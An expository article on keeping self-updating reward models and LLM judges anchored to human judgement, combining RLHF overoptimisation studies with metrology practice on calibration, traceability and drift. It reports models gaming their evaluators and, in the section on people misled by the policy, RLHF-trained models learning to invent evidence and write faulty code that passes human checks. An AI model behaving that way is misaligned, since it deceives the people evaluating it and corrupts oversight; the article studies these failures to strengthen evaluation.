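# How Much Human Grounding a Self-Updating Evaluator Needs to Stay Trustworthy

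## Learned evaluators and how they are updated

A learned evaluator is a model that scores the outputs of another model. AI developers use evaluators to train language models on tasks where no formula can check the answer, such as summarising an article. The evaluator scores what the language model writes, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores stand in for human judgement because asking people about every output would cost too much. The simplest evaluators learn from a fixed set of human judgements and are not updated afterwards. Some evaluators now keep learning during use, partly or wholly from labels that they or other models produce, and the scores of these self-updating evaluators can drift away from human judgement. Keeping them trustworthy requires human grounding, meaning human judgements used to train or check the evaluator, but how much they need is an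 open question.

### Policies, labels and scores

The usual way to put human judgement into a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they let the language model generate answers, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to score higher. The language model in this last step is called the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, which here are pieces of text.

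A preference label records which of two outputs a person prefers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. Their reward model is a language model with a small added output layer that returns a single number for a post and its summary.

Like a reward model, an LLM judge is an evaluator. It is a language model that receives an output with instructions for assessing it, and writes a verdict. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, class it as a verifier that assigns rewards.

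Most reward models turn preference labels into scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose one summary scores 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person will choose the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first summary and 1.31 if they chose the second, so the scores change most when the person makes a choice that the model gave a low probability.

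This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 0.73, so a raw reward has no natural zero, and the raw scores of two separately trained reward models can't be compared until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues chose theirs by shifting the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

Suppose a news service has a policy that summarises its articles and an evaluator that scores each summary from 0 to 1. The service sets the raw reward of an average summary by its own editors to 0 and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each raw reward into a score. A score of 0.73 is then a prediction that readers would choose the summary over an average one by the editors 73 times in 100. Only readers can show whether that prediction is right. The service retrains both the policy and the evaluator every week, and each retraining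 is one update round.

### Overoptimisation

Stiennon and colleagues observed the central difficulty, overoptimisation, in an experiment with human labellers. In overoptimisation, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The team trained a range of policies against one early reward model, some lightly and some hard, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, human preference diverged from what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, so higher scores went with worse summaries. The training labels had taken thousands of hours of labellers' time, which made it hard to measure the effect in more detail.

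Two years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by simulating the human. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the gold score at each stage.

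They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. They measured the policy's movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

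$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α drives the early gain and β the later loss. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The small model's own score gives no warning of either point, since it keeps climbing.

Larger reward models and more labels both improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, the standard safeguard, acted like early stopping in these runs. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve quality at a given distance. *Controllable AI* (2026) makes the same general point, that such penalties limit the policy's movement but do not correct a stale reward.

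The rise and fall seen with a simulated human also appeared with Stiennon's labellers, so the shape of the curve is well supported. The values of α and β are less well supported. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another in ways that they do not resemble people, and their set-up leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they actually want.

### Why a fixed evaluator gets worse

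Part of the problem is noise. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent random error. Choosing the highest-scoring summaries then favors both good summaries and those whose errors happened to raise their scores. If the errors vary as much as quality does, only half of any gain in score reflects a gain in quality. Gao and colleagues show that, for well-behaved noise, this effect shrinks the gain in quality but never reverses it.

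They mainly attribute the reversal to the policy moving away from the outputs the evaluator was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training labels, the reward model will score length highly, even at lengths that no person ever labelled. The news service could have this problem within weeks. Its readers compared summaries of 40 to 80 words and usually preferred the longer one, but the policy is now writing 200 words. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between an evaluator's accuracy on its training outputs and its accuracy on the optimised policy's outputs.

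An evaluator that never changes can still become less accurate when the outputs it scores change. ROUGE is a fixed formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from their supervised model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policies they had trained with human feedback. Those summaries had improved to the point where word overlap could no longer distinguish better ones from worse ones.

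Learned evaluators show a similar pattern. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one reward model and compared its scores with the other's. The two agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for optimisation gave higher scores.

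A developer could try to get ahead of the problem by buying more labels at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a limit on that strategy. In their analysis the achievable gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, the label term rises by only about 40%. It also follows that K should grow no faster than log M, since a policy that moves further is running on information the labels do not contain. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and selection among sampled answers stood in for actual policy training. The curve fitted closely, though with noisy labels and the smallest reward model a plain logarithm did about as well.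 The theory assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their quality. It does not cover a developer who waits to see what the policy writes and then asks people about that.

### Frozen, refreshed by people, refreshed by models

Developers can respond by freezing the evaluator and keeping the policy close to its starting point, by updating the evaluator with new human labels, or by updating it with model-generated labels.

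Roughly every week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare outputs from their newest policies, added the comparisons to their existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Meta's Llama 2 went through a similar weekly cycle, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The hypothetical news service's schedule is therefore realistic.

What does refreshing buy? Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds, each with a new reward model, and got an added gain of

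$$\beta\, d \log k$$

By this estimate, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it does not address the noise problem. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran four rounds, again with a simulated human. The gap between the evaluator and the gold model narrowed, but most of the gains had levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every design they tried.

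They also found that when each round continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had badly overoptimised did not recover, even with a new evaluator. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust choice. If that holds outside small simulated systems, correcting an evaluator late does not undo the damage to whatever it has already trained.

Human labelling is slow, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls it effective but expensive, which makes labels produced by models attractive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest and uses them as its next training pair. This happens at every training step without new human labels, a pace human labellers could not match. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the field as moving towards evaluators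 and policies that learn together.

Saving money and time is only part of the reason to use learned evaluators. Yang and colleagues point out that human evaluation gets harder as models produce longer chains of reasoning, and that people may need a model's help to find the errors at all in work near or beyond expert level. Unaided human labels for such work may be close to worthless.

A self-updating evaluator can reinforce its own mistakes. Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model for summaries was biased toward length. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. If an evaluator with that bias labels its own training pairs, it will pick the longer summary too often, the next version will learn from those picks, and the policy will write longer summaries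 in response. Agreement between successive versions, or with a test set the same model labelled, won't reveal the problem because the labels share the same bias.

Yang and colleagues warn that feedback from models can contain correlated errors, and that policies and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stalls. Adding more model-made labels does not help if they all carry the same error. The developer also loses the chain of comparisons that connects a score to a person's judgement, a property that measurement scientists call traceability.

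### How many labels, which ones and how often

Suppose the news service's average score climbs from 0.60 to 0.75 in ten weeks. The summaries may have improved, the evaluator may have started giving higher scores to the same work with each retraining, or the policy may have learned to produce something the evaluator overrates. Human labels can distinguish these explanations, which the scores alone cannot do. But asking how much human grounding is needed involves three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

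The number of human labels an evaluator needs depends on whether they are used to train it or to check it. Training takes many. Gao's reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons before they began to improve noticeably, and in Stiennon's experiments, each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons added only about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. Checking an evaluator is more like running an opinion poll and may take far fewer labels.

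Which outputs people label can matter as much as how many they label. Bai and colleagues tested this with two training sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only outputs from their early models. The other contained equal parts of those outputs, outputs selected by an early reward model, and outputs from the weekly-refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

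The timing of human checks is also a separate question. A budget of 5,200 labels a year allows 100 a week or 1,300 a quarter. A weekly check catches a fault earlier but measures it less precisely than a quarterly one. By the time of a quarterly check, the policy may have trained for thirteen rounds on bad scores, and Wolf's results suggest that some of the harm would remain. No published experiment seems to have directly measured how often a self-updating reward model should be checked. The closest evidence comes from weekly human refreshes, which nobody compared with a slower schedule, and from simulated humans, who don't get tired or change their minds.

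## How measurement science keeps instruments accurate

People who maintain scales and thermometers face much the same problem as the news service. A scale drifts with wear, its display doesn't show the error, and every check costs money. Metrology, the science of measurement, has established terms and procedures for keeping such instruments accurate. Developers can apply many of them to evaluators, although the procedures rely on assumptions that often don't hold for evaluators.

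### Traceability

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organisations, publishes the field's standard dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology. Under entry 2.41, a result has *metrological traceability* if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference. Every calibration in the chain adds some uncertainty to the result.

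Traceability belongs to the measurement result, so it can't come from the reputation of whoever made the instrument. In *What metrological traceability is and what it is not!*, Theodorsson (2022) warns medical laboratories against claiming traceability to the producer of a reference material. By the same reasoning, an evaluator's score is not traceable just because a well-known company built the evaluator or sold the labels.

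The reference can be the definition of a unit, a physical standard such as a weight, or a measurement procedure. A procedure can include human judgement, provided that someone records who judges, what they see and which question they answer. JCGM also calls for recording when the reference was in use. The time matters for evaluators because what readers want may change between 2023 and 2026.

"Documented" and "unbroken" mean that a record exists for every comparison between the reference and the result. If one record is missing, nobody can say how far the result might be from the reference, even if every instrument works perfectly. Each comparison also leaves some doubt about the remaining error, and this doubt accumulates along the chain. Metrologists usually express it as a standard deviation and call it the standard uncertainty. JCGM warns that traceability does not guarantee the absence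 of mistakes or an uncertainty small enough for the purpose. For example, a traceable kitchen scale can still have too much uncertainty for weighing medicine.

Traceability can also lapse. White, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance information in metrological traceability*, cite an older definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which traceability exists only while a laboratory keeps collecting evidence that its measurements are reliable. In their example, a laboratory measures the same object twice, a long time apart, using both its primary standard and an independent control standard each time.

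### Finding an error and correcting it

Suppose a scale shows 1,002 g with a 1,000 g reference weight on it. Calibration finds the 2 g error and its uncertainty by comparing the reading with the reference. Adjustment alters the scale until it shows 1,000 g. A shopkeeper could skip the adjustment and subtract 2 g from every reading. Under JCGM's entry 3.11, *adjustment of a measuring system*, an instrument must be calibrated before it is adjusted, and usually again afterward.

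Retraining an evaluator is an adjustment in this sense. A technician who adjusts a scale typically changes a fixed offset or the rate at which the reading rises with weight. Retraining can change billions of parameters at once, so a developer who corrects a bias towards long summaries may also alter how the evaluator scores sports reports. Taken literally, JCGM's rule would require the news service to compare the evaluator with human judgement again after every weekly retraining. Machine-learning papers often use "calibration" to mean the correction itself, which makes it easy to forget to check the evaluator again afterwards.

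Repeatability and accuracy are also easy to confuse. A scale that shows 1,002 g five times running for a 1,000 g weight is repeatable but wrong every time. JCGM defines *measurement repeatability* (entry 2.21) as agreement between measurements repeated under the same conditions, and *measurement accuracy* (entry 2.13) as closeness to the true value. Averaging many readings reduces random error but not systematic error, which stays the same from one reading to the next. An LLM judge that always gives the same verdict on the same summary is perfectly repeatable, but readers may still disagree with it. The length-biased reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained would have picked the same overlong summaries on every run.

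### Adding up the uncertainty

A gold dealer weighs a 1 kg bar on a shop scale. The scale's accuracy depends on a laboratory's standard weight, and the laboratory's weight depends on the national standard. Suppose the national standard has a standard uncertainty of 0.3 mg, the comparison between it and the laboratory's weight adds 0.4 mg, and the comparison between that weight and the shop scale adds 1.2 mg. If the errors are independent, they combine by root sum of squares:

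$$u = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 1.2^2} = 1.3 \text{ mg}$$

The total is smaller than the plain sum of 1.9 mg because independent errors sometimes cancel. Errors with a common cause would not cancel and could add up to the full 1.9 mg. Reducing the largest term helps most. Halving the scale's 1.2 mg would bring the total down to 0.78 mg, while halving the laboratory's 0.4 mg would only bring it down to about 1.25 mg. The numbers are invented, but NIST's *Calibration of Mass Standards* describes a real chain of this kind, from an internationally agreed value through a pool of metal standards and working standards to customers' weights.

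The news service could build a similar chain. At the top, a panel of expert readers studies each article in full and compares the policy's summary with an average summary by the editors. Trained annotators make the same comparison more cheaply, and the service checks their judgments against the panel's. It then calibrates the evaluator against the annotators. The score it reports for the policy is the evaluator's average over a sample of the week's summaries. The uncertainties in this table are again invented.

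| Link | Source of doubt | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Another panel might have chosen differently | 0.02 |
| Trained annotators | Annotators differ from the panel | 0.02 |
| Evaluator | Its scores differ from the annotators' choices | 0.04 |
| Policy score | The sample differs from the week's full output | 0.01 |

Combining the errors by root sum of squares gives 0.05. A score of 0.75 means that the panel would choose the policy's summary 75 times in 100, give or take 5. The 0.05 is too low if the errors share a cause. For example, annotators who like long summaries pass that preference on to the evaluator, whose own bias towards length may then shift scores in the same direction.

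The total also describes the evaluator only as it was on the day of the comparison. After ten retrainings, the service is using an evaluator that nobody has compared with anything, and the chain is broken. Metrologists can sometimes account for the time since a comparison by adding an uncertainty term for drift. In their *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (2026), Stock and Davidson carried a 2019 comparison of kilogram standards forward to 2025. They combined the comparison's uncertainty of 7.5 µg with 5 µg for possible drift in the standards since then, which gave 9.0 µg.

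If the news service thought ten retrainings could plausibly have moved its evaluator by 0.12, its total uncertainty would grow from 0.05 to 0.13, nearly as large as the 0.15 rise (from 0.60 to 0.75) it wants to explain. The 0.12 would be hard to justify. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which maintains the kilogram standards, can base its drift term on years of regular comparisons, but nobody seems to have published a comparable record for a self-updating evaluator.

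### When the reference is in doubt

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype of the Kilogram, a platinum–iridium cylinder kept in a vault near Paris by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). *The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) recounts its history. BIPM kept official copies beside the prototype and sent others to member countries, which traced their own standards to those copies.

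A history of BIPM published in 1927 extrapolated that the kilogram would be stable to one part in 100 million, or 10 µg, for 10,000 years. By about 1990, after only a century, most of the official copies had gained around 50 µg relative to the prototype. The copies might have become heavier or the prototype lighter, and the whole set might have been drifting together. Davis reports that nobody had a plausible mechanism. Weighing the cylinders against each other could not show which of these changes had happened, and the prototype weighed exactly one kilogram by definition, whatever happened to it. BIPM's supervising committee, CIPM (1993), acknowledged the "fundamental impossibility of drawing definite conclusions" about long-term stability and called for work towards a definition based on constants of nature.

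When BIPM next used the prototype, in 2014, it found that the official copies had changed in mass by only about 1 µg on average since the previous comparison, so the divergence had not continued. But the working standards BIPM used for everyday calibrations had lost mass, and according to CIPM (2015), the unit it passed on to other countries had shifted by 35 µg in 22 years. Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, attributes the loss to wear.

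The error had already passed down the calibration chain. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014) describes the surprise at NIST when BIPM recalibrated the US national kilogram in 2010 and found it 45 µg heavier than in 1999. The standard that NIST used to check it appeared 53 µg heavier. NIST had compared the two but noticed nothing, because both had apparently changed by nearly the same amount.

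Much of that change was probably BIPM's own error. The weights at the top of the calibration chain had worn, which made everything below them look heavier. *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, from Germany's national metrology institute (PTB), gives corrections that run roughly linearly from −4 µg for calibrations in 2003 to −35 µg for those in 2013. That trend implies a correction of about −26 µg for 2010, more than half of the US kilogram's apparent gain. BIPM could correct its old certificates because it had records of which standards it had used and when.

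Agreement between successive versions of an evaluator is no better evidence than the agreement between NIST's two kilograms. When an evaluator disagrees with its human reference, the disagreement alone does not show which one changed. BIPM's remedy was to limit how often it used its standards. Stock and Davidson describe three standards that BIPM uses once every five years, three that it uses once a year and six for current work. Wear from handling then appears as a growing difference between the standards used often and those used rarely.

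The General Conference on Weights and Measures approved a revision of the international system of units that took effect in May 2019 (CGPM, 2018). The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, which comes from quantum physics and can't wear out. Laboratories still need instruments to turn the constant into a mass, and those instruments disagree. Eight results available in 2017 differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. Countries therefore take their kilogram from an agreed value, which metrologists revise after each round of comparisons. Under the value in force since March 2026, the prototype that used to define the kilogram weighs 12 µg less than a kilogram, with an uncertainty of 20 µg. The data alone gave a difference of about 15 µg, but the responsible committee limited the change from the previous value to 5 µg to keep the unit stable.

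An evaluator's calibration chain has a human reference at the top, not a constant of nature. That reference is closer to the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram, or to the agreed value that replaced it in practice, and it needs its own stated uncertainty.

### Four assumptions behind the practice

Calibration works for a shop scale partly because the laboratory's reference weight is steadier than the scale. Human judgement is only sometimes steadier than the evaluator it is used to check. An evaluator that retrains every week can probably change faster than readers' standards do, so human judgement can serve as the reference. But a frozen evaluator can score the same text identically for years, while people disagree with one another and change their minds. If its scores diverge from a new batch of human labels, the labels may be what changed. Stored labels don't change, but they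 cover only outputs that existed when people labelled them.

A second assumption is that everyone knows what quantity the instrument measures. Mass has a definition, but "quality" has none until a developer supplies one. The news service defines it as how often its expert panel would choose the policy's summary. If the service cares about ordinary readers, it could measure the panel's choice very accurately and still be misled. The form of the labels is not much of an obstacle, since the draft fourth edition of JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023) treats a property as a quantity even if people can only rank it, and widens metrology to include sorting things into categories. The assumption therefore holds if the developer has written down which judgement the evaluator should predict, but not if the evaluator simply scores "helpfulness".

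Metrologists also assume that the instrument doesn't learn from the check. A scale doesn't get better at weighing a reference weight by having weighed it before. But an evaluator trained on the labels meant for checking it can reproduce those labels, and so pass the next check, without improving on anything else. The assumption holds for evaluators only if the developer sets aside audit labels that nobody uses for training or for choosing between models.

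An instrument can correct itself safely if its reference is independent. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson et al., 2024) describes a thermocouple, an electrical thermometer, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory. High temperatures degrade thermocouples and make their readings drift, so this one contains a small metal ingot with a known melting point. When the ingot melts, the device compares its reading with that temperature and recalibrates. The thermocouple cannot change the melting point. An evaluator that retrains on its own verdicts has no such fixed reference, because any change in the evaluator also changes the labels it trains on.

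The assumption that fails most seriously for evaluators is that nothing exploits the instrument's errors. Flour doesn't change in response to a faulty scale, but overoptimisation can shift a policy towards outputs that the evaluator scores too highly. Suppose the news service finds an average error of 0.04 on last week's summaries. This week's policy has had another round of training against the same evaluator and may have moved towards summaries where the error is larger. If so, the uncertainty estimated last week is too small for this week's summaries. This assumption fails by design for any evaluator that trains a policy, so even a frozen evaluator's calibration can go out of date.

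### Earlier attempts to apply metrology to AI

Researchers have borrowed from metrology before, mostly to improve tests of finished systems. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call for a separate profession of "model metrology". They compare AI testing to seventeenth-century microscopy, when the scientists who used microscopes also built them. They complain mainly that developers tune each generation of models to the same fixed tests until the scores stop being informative. They want tests that are designed for specific uses and generate new cases each time, such as one in which simulated customers try to talk an airline's chatbot into breaking its refund policy.

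Fresh cases make a test harder to memorise, but if the test changes along with the scores, the developer can't tell whether the evaluator has changed too. *Who Drifted* (2026) instead uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that an LLM judge scores repeatedly. Since the items and labels stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) applies the same idea to replacing one judge with another, which it treats as a change of instrument. A self-updating evaluator goes through such a change at every update. Developers probably need both fixed items, to detect changes in the evaluator, and new ones, to find errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

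*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that a clinical AI system is an instrument for measuring the patient's condition and so, like other instruments, should be calibrated before use and have a stated uncertainty. This is reasonable, but calibration needs a reference to compare the system against, and the requirement alone does not provide one.

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019), the earliest of these attempts, tested the human reference directly. It examined WS353, a widely used set of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers usually treated the average ratings as the truth and ranked AI systems by how well they matched those averages. Welty and colleagues found that individual ratings of a pair typically differed from its average by 1.7 points. When they compared four published systems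 with each rater separately, the differences between systems were too small to stand out from the differences between raters. They concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the four systems.

That conclusion may be too strong. All four systems faced the same raters, so a comparison within each rater could have detected smaller differences, and the systems ranked in the same order when Welty and colleagues collected new ratings. The new ratings did show that a human reference can change over time. Fifty different people rated the original pairs under the original guidelines, and their averages correlated with the old ones at 0.87. Some pairs changed far more, and many of these included names of people who had become less famous. The similarity rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19.

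## Human judgement as the reference standard

Welty and colleagues used a new group of raters to re-rate the similarity of "Arafat" and "peace". The lower score could mean that opinion had changed, that the new group understood similarity differently, or that people answer such an odd question inconsistently. A developer using human judgement as a reference has to distinguish between these explanations because they call for different remedies.

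### Four ways in which judgements vary

Suppose ten readers compare two summaries of an article about a hospital closure, and six of them choose summary A. The other four may disagree because they want something different from a summary. One of the six may be inconsistent, choosing B when she sees the same pair the next day although nothing has happened to change her mind. The readers' judgements may also change over time, so that a year later most of the ten choose B because hospital closures have become an election issue and B gives the waiting times. Or summary A may have induced an error, if the six chose it because it confidently states a false figure.

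| Kind of variation | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between people | Several people judge the same item at about the same time |
| Inconsistency within one person | One person judges the same item twice, a short time apart |
| Change over time | The same people judge the same items again after a long gap |
| Error induced by the output | People judge items whose right answer someone has established independently |

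### Disagreement and inconsistency

People can agree almost perfectly on a narrow question. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when an AI assistant should apply what it remembers about a user, two annotators judged whether a stated preference was relevant in each of 400 situations. They gave the same answer 99.25% of the time. Since two people can also agree by luck, researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

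$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa was 0.985 here, close to its maximum of 1. It can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. On another question in the same project, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They disagreed once, yet kappa was 0, because someone who accepts everything would match the other annotator that often by chance.

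Broader questions produce more disagreement, even among people whose own views are steady. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that suits graded scales, was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When annotators saw a pair again after a delay, with the two responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. That is a lenient test on a five-point scale, but it suggests that the disagreement was mostly between annotators, and that asking each of them more often would not have reduced it.

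*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people choose between two answers to a query and choose again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called an answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The paper tested its models only on the strong preferences. This makes the reference steadier but leaves out close calls, which a policy that already writes well will mostly produce.

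Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a preference to report, which may explain why their ratings change over three days. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In PRISM, a public collection of human ratings of AI responses, one person rated the same exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. Other answers express a view that the person formed on the spot. One annotator gave a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Of 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Those shares describe only the inconsistent cases, so they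 don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

Inconsistency did not average out in a second collection, PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The remaining annotators may not have been right, however. Someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent, so selecting for consistency may also select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

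Repeat tests, which check whether an annotator gives the same answer twice, can't detect that two annotators interpret a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both can answer consistently for years. The developer then needs to write a clearer question, because more labels or better statistics won't remove the ambiguity.

### A study of change over time

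*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) examines whether experts' ratings stay stable long enough to tune an AI system to them. Sixty-three researchers from six departments at Duke University rated seven research ideas, then seven more, typically about three weeks later. A language model generated six of the ideas in each wave. The seventh, the control, came from a recent paper in the researcher's own field and was identical in both waves. Nobody told the researchers that an idea would recur. They scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, for 7,938 ratings in all.

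Between the waves, the team adjusted an LLM evaluator to predict the first-wave ratings. The adjusted evaluator then picked six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100 candidates that had supplied the first six. The researchers rated the AI ideas 0.29 points higher than in the first wave, as expected if the adjustment had worked.

The control idea, with not a word changed, had meanwhile risen by 0.44 points. To correct for this, the team took each researcher's change on the AI ideas and subtracted the same researcher's change on the control:

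$$\text{corrected gain} = (A_2 - A_1) - (C_2 - C_1)$$

Here A is a researcher's average mark for the AI ideas, C is the mark for the control, and the subscripts give the wave. The apparent improvement disappeared after the correction, with an average gain of −0.156 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning to a snapshot of human opinion brought only a temporary gain. Their data are also compatible with a modest lasting gain, since the interval reaches 0.45, and with no drift, since the interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01. Whether that rise was statistically significant depended on how the team treated outliers.

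Much of the uncertainty comes from having only one control idea per person. The team estimated that one researcher's overall mark has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to show with confidence that the person's view had changed. Subtracting the control removes any drift that all the ideas share, but it also adds the control's noise to the result.

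The correction also assumes that the AI ideas drifted as much as the control did. A separate group of 24 people re-rated a full set of seven unchanged ideas, both AI and human, and their marks rose by only 0.13 on average, which could also be chance. If the AI ideas in the main study drifted by that amount, about 0.16 of the 0.29 gain would remain.

Two other results are more secure. Researchers were inconsistent when they marked the same idea twice, with a test–retest reliability of 0.586, where 1 means identical marks. The weight they gave each of the eight qualities in their overall mark did not change detectably, so they may have become a little more generous without changing what they valued.

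That distinction affects how a developer should collect labels. If people become more generous to everything, their ratings rise, but their choices between two outputs stay the same, just as adding a constant to both scores leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. Because the news service asks people to compare summaries, it has some protection against changes in generosity, but none against changes in what people value.

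### People misled by the policy

The outputs people judge can also mislead them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models by ordinary RLHF and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

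In one version of the experiment, the reward model had learned from stored human judgements of similar arguments. Training against it barely improved the model's answers, but the share of human verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than random guessing between the two possible answers. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. In a programming task with a ten-minute limit, the human error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, partly because the model had learned to write faulty programs that passed people's simple tests.

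Using such labels to correct an evaluator would make it less accurate. Agreement between annotators would not reveal the problem, because people misled by the same argument agree with one another, and they may well be misled again if asked a week later. Wen and colleagues could measure the error only because they had a better reference. For the reading task, three to five people had determined the correct answers with no time limit and without seeing the model's arguments. The models were small and the time limits short, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings.

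Annotators may also pass off a model's verdict as their own by pasting two summaries into a chatbot and submitting its choice. If the evaluator derives from a similar chatbot, the two will agree, and the check will pass without comparing the evaluator with human judgement. Repeated items won't catch this, because a chatbot can easily be more consistent than a person. The news service could have annotators do part of the work under supervision and compare those labels with the rest. Exposure to AI may also affect honest annotators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing AI-generated ideas could have shifted the baseline against which their researchers judged the control, though the study could not test this.

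### Can a drifting reference anchor anything?

A metrologist could object that an anchor has to stay where it is. Suppose the news service compares its evaluator with its editors in January and again in June. Write E for the evaluator's average score and H for the editors' verdict on the same scale. The gap between them then changes by

$$\Delta(E - H) = \Delta E - \Delta H$$

The service has measured one number and wants to know two, as BIPM did with its metal cylinders.

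The objection correctly rules out treating any one batch of labels as the truth, but the service can collect more information about H. If it mixes summaries from January into the June batch, it can estimate ΔH from the editors' verdicts on them. Zhang and colleagues recommend including such repeated controls in every round of updates and reporting how consistent the raters were. Their study shows that one control per person is too few. Controls also become less reliable over time, because an editor may remember a summary or find that the story no longer matters. They also measure how people judge last winter's style of writing, which the policy may no longer produce.

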